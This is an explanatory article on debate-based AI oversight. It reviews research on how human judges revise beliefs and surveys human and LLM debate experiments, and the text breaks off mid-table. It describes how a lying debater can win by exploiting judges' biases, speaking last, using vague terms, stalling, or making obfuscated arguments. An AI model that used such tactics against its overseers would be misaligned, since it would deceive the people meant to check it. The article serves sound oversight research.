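# What research on human belief revision implies for debate-based AI oversight

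## How AI debate works and what it asks of a human judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, usually a person with less knowledge than either system, decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

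Debate is meant to address a weakness in how developers train AI systems. In much of that training, human raters compare outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. This works for a joke or a one-page summary. With a long proof, or a program too tangled to follow by reading, the rating mostly reflects how good the answer looks. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect the problem to grow as AI systems match or exceed people on a wide range of tasks, since people may then be unable to judge efficiently what the systems do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the stronger claim that on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, human approval does not indicate correctness. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of several candidate solutions.

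### One debate, step by step

Suppose a town clerk has to decide whether a twelve-tonne bus may cross an old bridge. The file on the bridge is nine hundred pages long, and the clerk is not an engineer. Two AI debaters have read the whole file.

Both debaters receive the question. Debater A answers yes and Debater B answers no. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A cites a 2019 survey that put the bridge's limit at eighteen tonnes. B replies that a flood damaged a pier in 2021, and that an engineer's letter cut the limit to seven tonnes until the council repaired the pier. A produces a contractor's invoice for pier repairs, dated 2022. B points out that the invoice is for the south pier and the letter is about the north one. The clerk checks the line in each document, sees that B is right about the piers, and gives B the win.

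Debate is a zero-sum game in which each debater argues only to raise its own chance of winning. If the debate is part of training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make the winning kind of play more likely. The two debaters can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself, as Go programs have done.

The clerk's opinion could easily have flipped after every statement, so Irving and colleagues would ideally end a debate when the losing side has nothing left that it expects to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. The debate also followed a single thread. The file presumably has plenty on the parapet and the width of the road, but neither debater raised them. Strong debaters would have brought up the parapet if that could win the debate. If both are strong, the one path they took through the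 tree of possible arguments is then evidence about the whole tree, and the clerk doesn't have to read the other 898 pages. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

### Why its inventors expected honesty to win

The method relies on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A debater defending a false answer has to meet every challenge, while the opponent needs only one that works. Each defense also adds a new statement that must fit everything else in the file. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this claim holds, training would settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing its strategy, and that both debaters would then be telling the truth as convincingly as they could.

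The claim depends on judges rejecting an argument once one flaw in it is exposed, even when the same debater has made other points that sound good. People may not find this rule natural. Without it, a debater could make more claims than its opponent had time to answer, and short debates would settle very little. Irving and colleagues foresaw that a judge who has seen one side's weaker point refuted may still be swayed by its more moving one.

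The theoretical support for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work different problems take. A reliable but slow verifier working alone can settle only questions with a quick method of solution. If a prover of unlimited ability supplies a solution, the verifier can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, much as anyone can check a completed sudoku. If two such provers take opposite sides and alternate, the verifier can settle a far larger class of questions, known as PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length. In a two-move debate, the first prover wins if there is a statement x that the verifier accepts whatever the reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(x, y) = 1, where H is the verifier's decision. Longer debates add more alternations of ∃ and ∀.

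Counting prime numbers shows how a verifier can settle a large claim with very little checking. Alice states how many primes there are in a range of about a trillion numbers, and how many of them are in the lower half. Subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it, Bob again picks a false part, and after forty halvings they disagree about a single number. The verifier only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime. If Alice's first total was true, Bob never had a winning reply.

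The proof assumes that the verifier does the small tasks correctly and that the debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only". The judge in their one formal experiment was an image classifier, whose accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% when an honest agent and a lying one chose the pixels. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a related set-up, in which a person questions a single model, and allows for human error. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The second rate cannot be derived mathematically and has to be measured in people.

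### What nobody knew about the judge

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, the first worry they listed was that people might believe whatever they want to hear. If Debater A starts from a falsehood the judge already accepts, Debater B may have no reply whose premises the judge will grant. Another worry was that many sound judgements combine a lot of weak evidence, whereas a debate focuses on one point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* still lists combining correlated evidence among the problems for which debate has no good solution. Irving and colleagues also proposed testing whether a debate is making progress by asking the judge's opinion after each statement and checking whether it is still changing widely at the end. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reduces much of this to the condition that exposing a flaw is useful only if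 the judge recognises it as a flaw.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned these worries into a research programme. They described debate as an amplifier. If a biased judge adjusts when someone points out the bias, debate leads to better answers than the judge could have reached alone, but if the judge welcomes whatever confirms the bias, the debaters will reinforce it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, but they called this an intuition and did not know whether people are above it.

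Most of their questions were about individual judges. They asked how well an untrained person judges, whether good judges can be told from bad ones without an answer key, whether judging skill carries over between subjects, and whether training improves it. They also asked which kinds of question people judge best, whether restricting the debaters' style would help, and whether groups judge better than individuals.

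To answer these questions, they proposed experiments without AI. People would play the debaters, because in 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. The experiments didn't need to wait for better AI, since the judge would still be human. In their view, a useful experiment needs a question whose true answer the experimenters know and the judge does not. The false answer must be plausible, the full proof must be too long to fit in the debate, and the judge must be able to check at least some of the facts. The debaters must also be good at lying. If they lie badly, the honest side wins and the experimenters learn nothing about debates with an AI system that has practised.

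In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson who had sat through the whole exchange picked the liar because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it chose correctly. Irving and Askell themselves call these two debates anecdotes, but the first shows that a judge can choose wrongly even when the honest debater is competent and the right argument is available.

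### What experimenters compare and measure

In the experiments that followed, an *information gap* means that the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot, as with the bridge file. The 2018 paper introduced this set-up because there were no machines that could think better than people, so it used debaters that knew more instead. This substitute is convenient but imperfect, because a debater with a file can quote the decisive line from it, which may not be possible for a debater whose only advantage is having reasoned further.

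Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser, AI or human, argues for an assigned answer and takes the judge's questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so always believing the adviser gives the judge the right answer only half the time. Like a debater, the adviser brings information and tries to persuade, so comparing debate with consultancy comes closer to isolating the effect of an opponent than comparing debate with a judge who has no help.

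Experimenters usually assign sides in debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater a statement to defend for three rounds and forbids it to concede. In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters force a debater to lie as a test, reasoning that if honesty beats every liar, a debater trained to win will become honest. Win rates from such experiments measure how judges cope with a determined liar, but not how often a trained system would choose to lie.

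A judge's *prior belief* is what the judge thinks before the debate starts, and how strongly. *Belief revision* is the change from that prior. Experimenters need to record the prior because final verdicts alone can hide how the debate changed judges' beliefs. Suppose 70 of 100 judges end up right. The same 70 may have been right at the start, with nobody changing their verdict. Or the debate may have corrected 30 judges who were wrong and misled 30 who were right. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second the debate changed 60 verdicts, half of them for the worse. Irving and Askell therefore asked their judges how confident they were both before and after reading.

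*Calibration* is the match between how confident judges are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. A judge can be fairly accurate but badly calibrated, which matters to anyone who wants to give confident verdicts more weight.

### The question restated for cognitive scientists

By 2026 language models could argue at length on nearly anything, and people no longer had to stand in for the debaters, but the questions about the judge remained. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, is largely a problem about people. Human judgements enter at every stage, from choosing training data to auditing finished systems, yet their cognitive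 and social properties "remain strikingly under-examined". The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision: people's judgements are biased and shift with the context, their values differ and conflict, they can attend to only so much material, they have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise, and they cannot reliably verify work beyond their own expertise.

Debate most directly addresses the last of these, since the opponent does the searching that the judge lacks the expertise to do. It also requires less of the judge's attention. It has no obvious remedy for biased judgement and may amplify it. Experiments that need a known right answer provide little evidence about contested values.

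UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, builds on Irving and Askell and states the problem more operationally. The problem is how to get good outputs from a model when their quality is knowable in principle, but the raters whose judgements shape the model know less than it does. One sub-question is whether people could tell which of two copies of a strong model was correct if one copy pointed out flaws in the other's argument. Another is whether it helps to give less weight to unsure or poorly calibrated raters. The agenda treats human error as something to design around, which seems a more useful starting point than asking whether people are rational in general.

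### Three uses of a verdict

How accurate the judge must be depends on how the verdict is used. The clerk wants help with one decision, so debate succeeds if clerks who read a debate are right more often than clerks who do not. An improvement from 60% to 75% would be well worth having.

An auditor might instead use verdicts to evaluate a model, running debates over a thousand of its answers to estimate how many are correct. Random mistakes by the judges are tolerable if the auditor knows roughly how common they are and can correct the total. A shared bias towards answers that sound technical would do more harm, because the auditor would report the model as more accurate than it is.

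The third use of debate, and the one its inventors mainly had in mind, is as a training signal. OpenAI describes debate as a way to get such a signal for complex goals. After training, the model can answer users without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise tests debate as a source of reward labels more than as help for a human reader. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. The human judges' good and bad habits would then affect far more debates than people ever read.

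The improved clerks still get 25% of verdicts wrong, and the effect on training depends on whether those errors are random. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but if the errors follow a pattern, the debaters can find it. Voudouris (2026) warns in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots.

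## Which errors by a judge let the false answer win

Only some judging mistakes help a liar. A judge can be too cautious about all evidence and still pick the right side every time, but one who slightly overrates technical language will award wins to anyone who learns to write it. Simple arithmetic helps distinguish the harmful mistakes from the harmless ones.

### Arguments as numbers that add up

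Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Under it, the force of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if an answer is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival answer is true. Take the clerk with the bridge file again. If an engineer's warning letter is six times as likely to exist when the bridge is too weak as when it is strong enough, the clerk should multiply the odds of "too weak" by 6. (Odds are the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its rival, so a probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7.)

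Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

On this scale, 0 means an even chance, and a positive number favours the answer in question. Independent pieces of evidence add up. Two pieces are independent if, once we know which answer is correct, seeing one doesn't change how likely the other is. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) applies this rule to debates. Its ideal judge starts from the prior, adds the evidence one debater has shown, and subtracts the evidence the other has shown.

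Real judges may depart from this at several points. A simple imperfect judge looks like this, with everything in log-odds of the true answer:

belief after = prior + (weight × true side's evidence) − (weight × false side's evidence) + presentation

The two weights can differ, and the presentation term covers anything about the delivery, other than evidence, that sways the judge. An ideal judge has both weights at 1 and a presentation term of 0. The formula is illustrative and not fitted to data, and the numbers in the example are arbitrary.

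### Five judges, one debate

Suppose the bridge really is too weak, and the clerk initially gives that answer a probability of 30%. The case for the true answer has a likelihood ratio of 6, and the case for the false answer has a ratio of 2. In natural log odds, the ideal judge's sum is −0.85 + 1.79 − 0.69 = 0.25, which corresponds to a probability of 56%. Four other judges read the same debate.

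| Judge | Weight on true case | Weight on false case | Presentation | Final belief in true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 56% |
| Gives all evidence half weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 43% |
| Discounts the unwelcome case | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 39% |
| Reacts against the unwelcome case | −0.2 | 1 | 0 | 13% |
| Swayed by the false side's style | 1 | 1 | −0.35 | 48% |

Only the ideal judge votes for the true answer. The judge who discounts the unwelcome case still moves towards the truth, from 30% to 39%. A psychologist studying whether people respond to evidence could count that as a success, but in training, the debater arguing for the false answer would get the reward. Updating in the right direction doesn't guarantee reaching the right verdict, or vice versa.

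The false answer wins if the judge gives the true case any weight below about 0.86. A negative weight, which would produce a backfire effect, does more damage but isn't necessary for the false answer to win. It is also easy to mistake a fall in the judge's confidence in the true answer for backfire. Even if the judge ignored the true case, that confidence would fall from 30% to 18%, because the false side was arguing too.

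Giving all evidence too little weight is less dangerous than it looks in the table. If the judge starts at 50%, the prior term is zero, so the verdict depends only on the weight times the difference between the two cases. A positive weight can't change the sign of that difference, so uniform under-weighting never flips the verdict. The half-weight judge would end at 63% instead of 75%, less confident but still right. A judge who starts at 30% and sees the same evidence needs a weight above about 0.77 to get past 50%. Uniform under-weighting does harm by keeping judges close to where they started, which helps whichever debater defends the answer they already favored.

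An error on one side's evidence works differently, because a debater may be able to cause it or choose answers that benefit from it. The presentation bonus of 0.35 in the last row has about the same effect as an extra piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. It decides this debate because the ideal margin was only 0.25. The judge would still have ended at 68% from an even prior. If the honest debater can write just as well, the two bonuses cancel. The problem is any technique that works better for a false answer than for a true one, such as telling a clean, simple story when the truth is messy.

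Errors can also be random or shared among judges. Suppose each judge adds a private random error, with a standard deviation of 1, to the ideal total of 0.25. About 60% of judges would vote for the truth, and a large panel of independent judges would nearly always reach the right verdict. If every judge also has the presentation bias of −0.35, only 46% vote for the truth, and enlarging the panel makes the wrong verdict more likely. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes the general point that majority votes can amplify weakly bad judgement as well as weakly good judgement.

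### People who move too little

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied a tendency close to the half-weight judge's, which they call conservatism. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965), a report to the US Air Force, describes an early experiment. Five students each saw a bag of 100 poker chips, either mostly red or mostly blue. They knew the exact proportions, either 70 to 30 or 60 to 40, and the starting odds. The experimenter drew twenty chips, putting each one back, and after every draw the students said how probable each kind of bag was.

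The right answer is easy to work out. With a 70–30 bag, each red chip drawn beyond the number of blue ones multiplies the odds of "mostly red" by 7/3, so a surplus of four raises the probability from 50% to 97%. The students adjusted their estimates much less, and most of them treated a 70–30 bag as though it were close to 50–50. When the evidence justified more than 99.9% certainty, they gave estimates between 80% and 90%.

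Edwards and his colleagues found they could describe these answers by raising the correct likelihood ratio to a power below one. On the log scale, that power is the weight in the formula above. In a follow-up with fifteen students, individual weights ran from about 0.15 to 0.76. With a weight of 0.31, the value for a group who gave their estimates as spoken odds, a surplus of four red chips would produce a belief of 74%. The report describes the power rule as far too crude to be plausible, even though it fitted the first experiment's data as well as the scatter allowed.

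In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that people were equally conservative whatever the prior and however much data they had seen. Paying them for accuracy brought their estimates somewhat closer to Bayes' rule. Estimates came closest when people gave odds on a logarithmic scale, which suggests that some of the conservatism comes from reluctance to write down numbers near 0% or 100%. An experimenter who records a debate judge's beliefs only as percentages may therefore understate how far the debate moved those beliefs.

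Phillips and Edwards also found that conservatism shrank as each piece of data became less informative, and the 1965 report found that people gave very weak evidence too much weight. This uneven weighting could matter a good deal in a debate. Suppose the true side has one strong argument with a likelihood ratio of 6, and the false side has four weak ones with a combined ratio of 2. A judge who starts at 50% and gives the strong argument a weight of 0.5 and the weak ones a weight of 1.5 ends at 46% and votes for the false answer. Those weights are made up, and arguments are very different from coloured chips. If the pattern does carry over, though, a debater with a poor case gains by splitting it into many small arguments.

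Conservatism may also not be an error at all. *The importance of being conservative* proves that overlooking dependence between pieces of data, or treating unreliable data as reliable, is likely to give odds that are too extreme. Debates contain plenty of dependent and unreliable data. A contractor's invoice and a council minute copied from that invoice are one piece of evidence, and a clerk who multiplies their likelihood ratios counts it twice. The debaters also choose what to show. A judge who discounts both debaters' evidence may be closer to the right answer than the "ideal" judge in the table, whose arithmetic is only right if the likelihood ratios already allow for dependence, unreliability and selection.

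### Who speaks last

The formula treats a debate as a whole, but a judge reads it in order. The best-known account of order effects is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, a person adjusts their current belief with each new piece of evidence, by an amount that depends on the belief itself. Ibrahim and Shehata, in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast effect: the stronger the current belief, the more contrary information lowers it and the less supporting information raises it.

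A small example shows why this favours the last speaker. Suppose each supporting argument closes half the gap between the judge's current belief and 100%, and each opposing argument halves that belief. Starting from 50%, support followed by opposition moves the belief to 75% and then 37.5%. Reversing the order moves it to 25% and then 62.5%, so the same two arguments leave the judge favouring whichever side spoke last.

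The model predicts that order makes no difference if all the arguments point the same way, as *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) also says. A debate never meets that condition, because the debaters argue for opposite answers. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that later items counted for more when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

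How the experimenter asks for the judgement seems to matter as much as the order of the evidence. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a criminal case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Participants who gave a probability of guilt after every item ended at 67% when the prosecution went last and at 48% when the defence did. Order made no significant difference for participants who read each side's evidence as a block and gave a judgement after each block. Hogarth and Einhorn had expected the side that went last to gain in complex tasks like this one under either procedure.

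Irving and colleagues proposed asking for the judge's opinion after each statement in a debate. This is the item-by-item procedure, so it may create the last-speaker advantage that a researcher would want to rule out. But it also has a merit, since the item-by-item group's answers were generally close to what Bayes' rule implied from their own previous belief and their own rating of each item. The block group departed from Bayes' rule when the defence came last, ending at 50% when their own ratings implied 63%. If each step was roughly Bayesian and the final beliefs still differed, either people rated the same item differently depending on what came before it or small deviations accumulated.

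Judges may also fall into two groups that the average doesn't distinguish. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, showed people four signals about a hidden state, three favouring the right state and one favouring the wrong one. Most participants updated in the right direction and ended up at much the same belief whatever the order. Between a quarter and a third overreacted when the conflicting signal came last. Their belief in the right state was then 25 to 57 percentage points lower, often low enough to favour the wrong one. A debater who speaks last and makes one surprising point could be very persuasive to this minority.

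Sarnoff's results also count against the simple formula, which belongs to a family of weighted log-odds models that assume the current belief contains everything that matters about the past. Contrary to that assumption, most participants reached more extreme beliefs by working through a sequence of signals than when the experimenter gave them the same starting belief and showed them one more signal. The difference was as large as 15 percentage points. The models also fitted poorly after the first update. The formula is therefore useful for classifying errors but unsuited to predicting what a judge will believe in round four.

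### When the judge makes no mistakes

A false answer can win even when the judge makes no errors. Kovařík and Carey study a simplified debate in which the world is a long list of features and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge has the correct prior and updates perfectly, but hears only N arguments from each side. If the answer depends on at most N features, an honest debater can reveal them all and the true answer wins, but with N + 1 features the result can be as wrong as possible.

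Three problems can let the false answer win. Some questions are unfair. To show that every bolt on a bridge is sound, the honest debater has to go through all of them, while the dishonest debater only has to change the subject. Some debates are unstable, and the judge feels sure after each argument but changes sides after the next. The dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that the honest debater must use a turn to explain away.

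A debate that is too short can let the false answer win even when the evidence is independent and the judge weighs it correctly. Each debater makes its strongest arguments first, so a true answer supported by many modest arguments is at a disadvantage. The judge's error is the difference in total strength between the arguments each side had no time to make. Suppose the true side has ten arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, and the false side has two with a likelihood ratio of 3 each. Starting from an even prior, a judge who heard everything would give the true answer a probability of 87%. After only two arguments from each side, the same judge would give it 20%.

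Kovařík and Carey also say that if swapping the speaking order greatly changes the debaters' payoffs, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. With independent evidence and an ideal judge, the order should make no difference, so an order effect in that case suggests an error by the judge. In other debates, the effect could equally come from the question. They leave biased judges to future work, but suggest starting with a judge whose prior is wrong. In the log-odds formula, a wrong prior is a fixed handicap that one side's arguments have to overcome.

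### A checker with an error rate

The person in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* doesn't weigh arguments but runs a series of checks on one claim, rejecting it at the first failure and accepting it after enough passes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

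1 − c(1 − q)

This assumes the worst case, in which every mistaken check lets the false claim through. The limits for successive checks multiply, so adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass them all. But a true claim has to pass them too, and the person may err on each one. In one example, q is 0.2, and the person starts at 98.5% reliability and loses 0.1 percentage points with each check. If the designer will tolerate accepting 10% of false claims and rejecting 20% of true ones, any review of two to eleven checks meets both targets.

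Several small checks can protect against false claims better than one complete check. In an example with assumed error rates, a person who tests a claimed matrix product by multiplying the two matrices in full does the work correctly 93.8% of the time, so they may accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time. Five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time, lower that limit to 3.3%. They also lower the guaranteed rate of accepting true claims from 94% to 91%.

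This model has no opposing debater, and its hardest case shows what one could add. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule meets all of its 100 requirements, when it actually violates one. A person checks one requirement at random each time and judges it correctly in 90% of cases. They would need more than 300 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting the false claim down to 5%. Someone who never made mistakes would still need about 299, so nearly all of the checks are needed because the person doesn't know where to look. If an opponent points out the violated requirement, a single check exposes the false claim 90% of the time. However, an opponent of a *true* claim can also demand checks. After ten of them, the chance that this person has made no mistake falls to 35%.

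The reliability figure c must also be a minimum that holds however the conversation goes, including when the AI system presents accurate material in a form that makes the check harder. An average is not enough, because a judge who gets 90% of checks right overall may get only half right when the relevant lines are in two long tables, and a debater trained to win would have reason to present the material that way.

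## Debates in which only the debaters can read the source

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began running the kind of experiment that Irving and Askell had called for, with people as both debaters and judges. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, set a demanding target: judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. The team tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but settled on short physics puzzles, because these made the judge deal with unfamiliar concepts. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water. When the cube melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? (It stays the same.)

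At first the debaters exchanged free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to online workers, but worried that they would rush. It then tried clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. A liar could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or answer with a new one, and the judge would lose track of which objections still stood. The case for debate depends on the honest side being able to steer the argument to the liar's weak spot, which it often couldn't do in free text.

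Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. Each debater made two to four short claims, the opponent objected, and the next round dealt with just one disputed objection. The judge decided the debate on the last, narrow disagreement. Vague wording then became the liar's most effective tactic. In a version of the ice puzzle, the liar argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water needn't spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The liar could pick whichever meaning supported the step being challenged.

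The team addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy has no record of which step was attacked later, so it can't adjust its definition to defend that step. With human debaters, the team approximated this by returning to an earlier point in the debate.

### An error that neither side can find

Cross-examination didn't solve the problem of arguments that are too long or confusing for the debaters themselves. Barnes played both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But the liar could use Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the distances were unequal. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.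 The team later called this an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that both debaters know to be false although neither can say which step is wrong.

Alice and Bob's prime-counting game shows how such an argument can win. Bob could beat a lying Alice because he always knew which half of the range she had miscounted. Suppose instead that both know the true total for a trillion numbers, but can count exactly only in blocks of about a million and must estimate the counts for ranges in between. Alice overstates the total by 64 and divides the excess between the two halves at each split, so that both figures look plausible. Bob knows there is an error, but his estimates are too rough to locate it, so he guesses which half to challenge. After twenty halvings they reach one of about a million blocks. Only about 64 of those blocks contain an error, so Bob's chance of landing on one is roughly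 1 in 16,000. Alice's figure for the final block is almost always correct, and Bob loses.

This failure can happen even when the judge is unbiased. The transcript would look nearly the same whether Alice or her opponent is lying. Either way, the judge sees a long argument from Alice whose checked steps all hold, and an opponent who insists that there's a mistake somewhere. The likelihood ratio of that transcript is close to 1, so an ideal judge should keep about the same belief they started with. Changing the judging rule doesn't help. Liars will win with long false arguments if the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent can't show a flaw, and they can defeat long true ones if the judge rejects arguments on suspicion alone.

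### Arguments that added nothing to the quotations

The next experiments used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. A debater who spots a false claim about a story can often point to the line that contradicts it. Because the stories are invented, general knowledge is little help in answering the questions.

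Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters, with one to three short extracts as evidence. Writers earned a bonus for every judge they persuaded, and the bonus was five times larger for a wrong answer.

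The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look through the story. They worked under three conditions in turn: with the story alone, with the extracts added, and with the extracts and arguments added. Adding the extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't. For about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both people who skimmed the story and people who read it all. On those questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with the arguments as well.

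Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers never answered each other. They doubted that time was the problem because pilot judges did about equally well with 60 seconds and with 120. Mistrust may have played a part. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some of them after finding too many misleading. Judges also slightly favoured longer arguments, by about 1.2 percentage points per ten extra words. True and false arguments were about equally long, so this favoured neither side.

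*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested the explanation about missing replies by adding a round of rebuttals. The experiment used the better half of a pilot group of 32 judges, who had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. Without arguments, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1% of the time. They were right 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals, and wrong about 20% of the time at both points. The bonuses were then changed so that judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments. The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under either bonus scheme. With only 16 judges, the experiment could have missed a modest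 benefit, although accuracy under the first scheme was slightly lower with arguments than without.

The researchers considered the questions a more likely explanation for the result than bad writing. Some were about a story's mood or general meaning, and both answers to those were partly defensible. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result, since the researchers rated both true and false arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

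In the second experiment, even the judges who saw no arguments had extracts that two opposing writers had chosen. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding arguments to a debate's quotations when judges can also search the story themselves. It didn't test whether two opposing sides are better than one adviser.

### Judges who never saw the story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, but did not let judges read the story. Judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the extracts they quoted, which the software highlighted as word-for-word. The 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 students from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Each debater had 750 characters per round, of which up to 250 could be quotation. A consultant had twice as much, so that debate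 and consultancy rounds could contain the same amount of text.

The judges could question the debaters, stated a probability each round, and decided when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally gave the true answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the session. Before that penalty, giving the true answer 50% scored −1, giving it 90% scored −0.15, and giving it 10% scored −3.32. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe.

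Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between humans and 74% of 96 sessions with a human consultant. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The researchers also added consultancy several months after the debates had begun, so the two conditions didn't run side by side. Because some questions were ambiguous or faulty, the researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have been right only about 92.5% of the time.

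A lying human consultant fooled the judge 40% of the time. Because the consultant had no opponent, the judge had to get the damaging passage from the person who was hiding it. The researchers traced 52% of the mistakes in consultancy to a failure to do so. Consultancies were also longer, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7 for debates. Judges in human consultancies averaged a score of −1.24, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "50%" at the start. In human debates, the average was −0.89.

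Judges differed widely in skill. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, so the rest, as a group, fell below the 84% average. Judges were also overconfident when they felt most certain. When they gave an answer at least a 95% chance, they were right 88% of the time. Such errors lowered their scores. Someone who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% would have averaged −0.63 before the penalty for length, whereas the real judges averaged about −0.8.

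About two dozen human debates ended in a wrong verdict, often for more than one reason. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument. In a third, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the honest debater could not answer the point that had just persuaded the judge. In 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and only 8% involved rhetoric or style.

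In practice, judges nearly followed the rule that one exposed flaw should defeat an argument. Michael and colleagues didn't tell them to punish lies, but judges usually turned firmly against any debater they caught in an obvious one. This sometimes helped a liar, who convinced the judge that the honest debater had lied. Obfuscated arguments caused no significant problems, presumably because a debater who had read the story could usually find the relevant passage.

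The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of the AI debates and 80% of the AI consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for people. It was also unconvincing when it argued for false answers, so an opponent was of little use in exposing them. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the false answer, and only 74% of the time when it argued for the true one.

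### More persuasive debaters

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues did find an advantage with AI debaters (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). They made GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive by having it write sixteen drafts of each argument. A preference model, which couldn't see the story, then picked the draft most likely to win. Debates lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote at the same time and had at most 150 words each, while consultants had 300.

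The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, choosing them for agreement with one another and for the quality of their explanations. They did not select for accuracy, because in real oversight nobody would have the answers. The main test produced 953 human verdicts on 47 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts in this experiment and the 2023 one. "No help" means the judge saw only the question and the two answers.

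| Judges | Debaters or consultants | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
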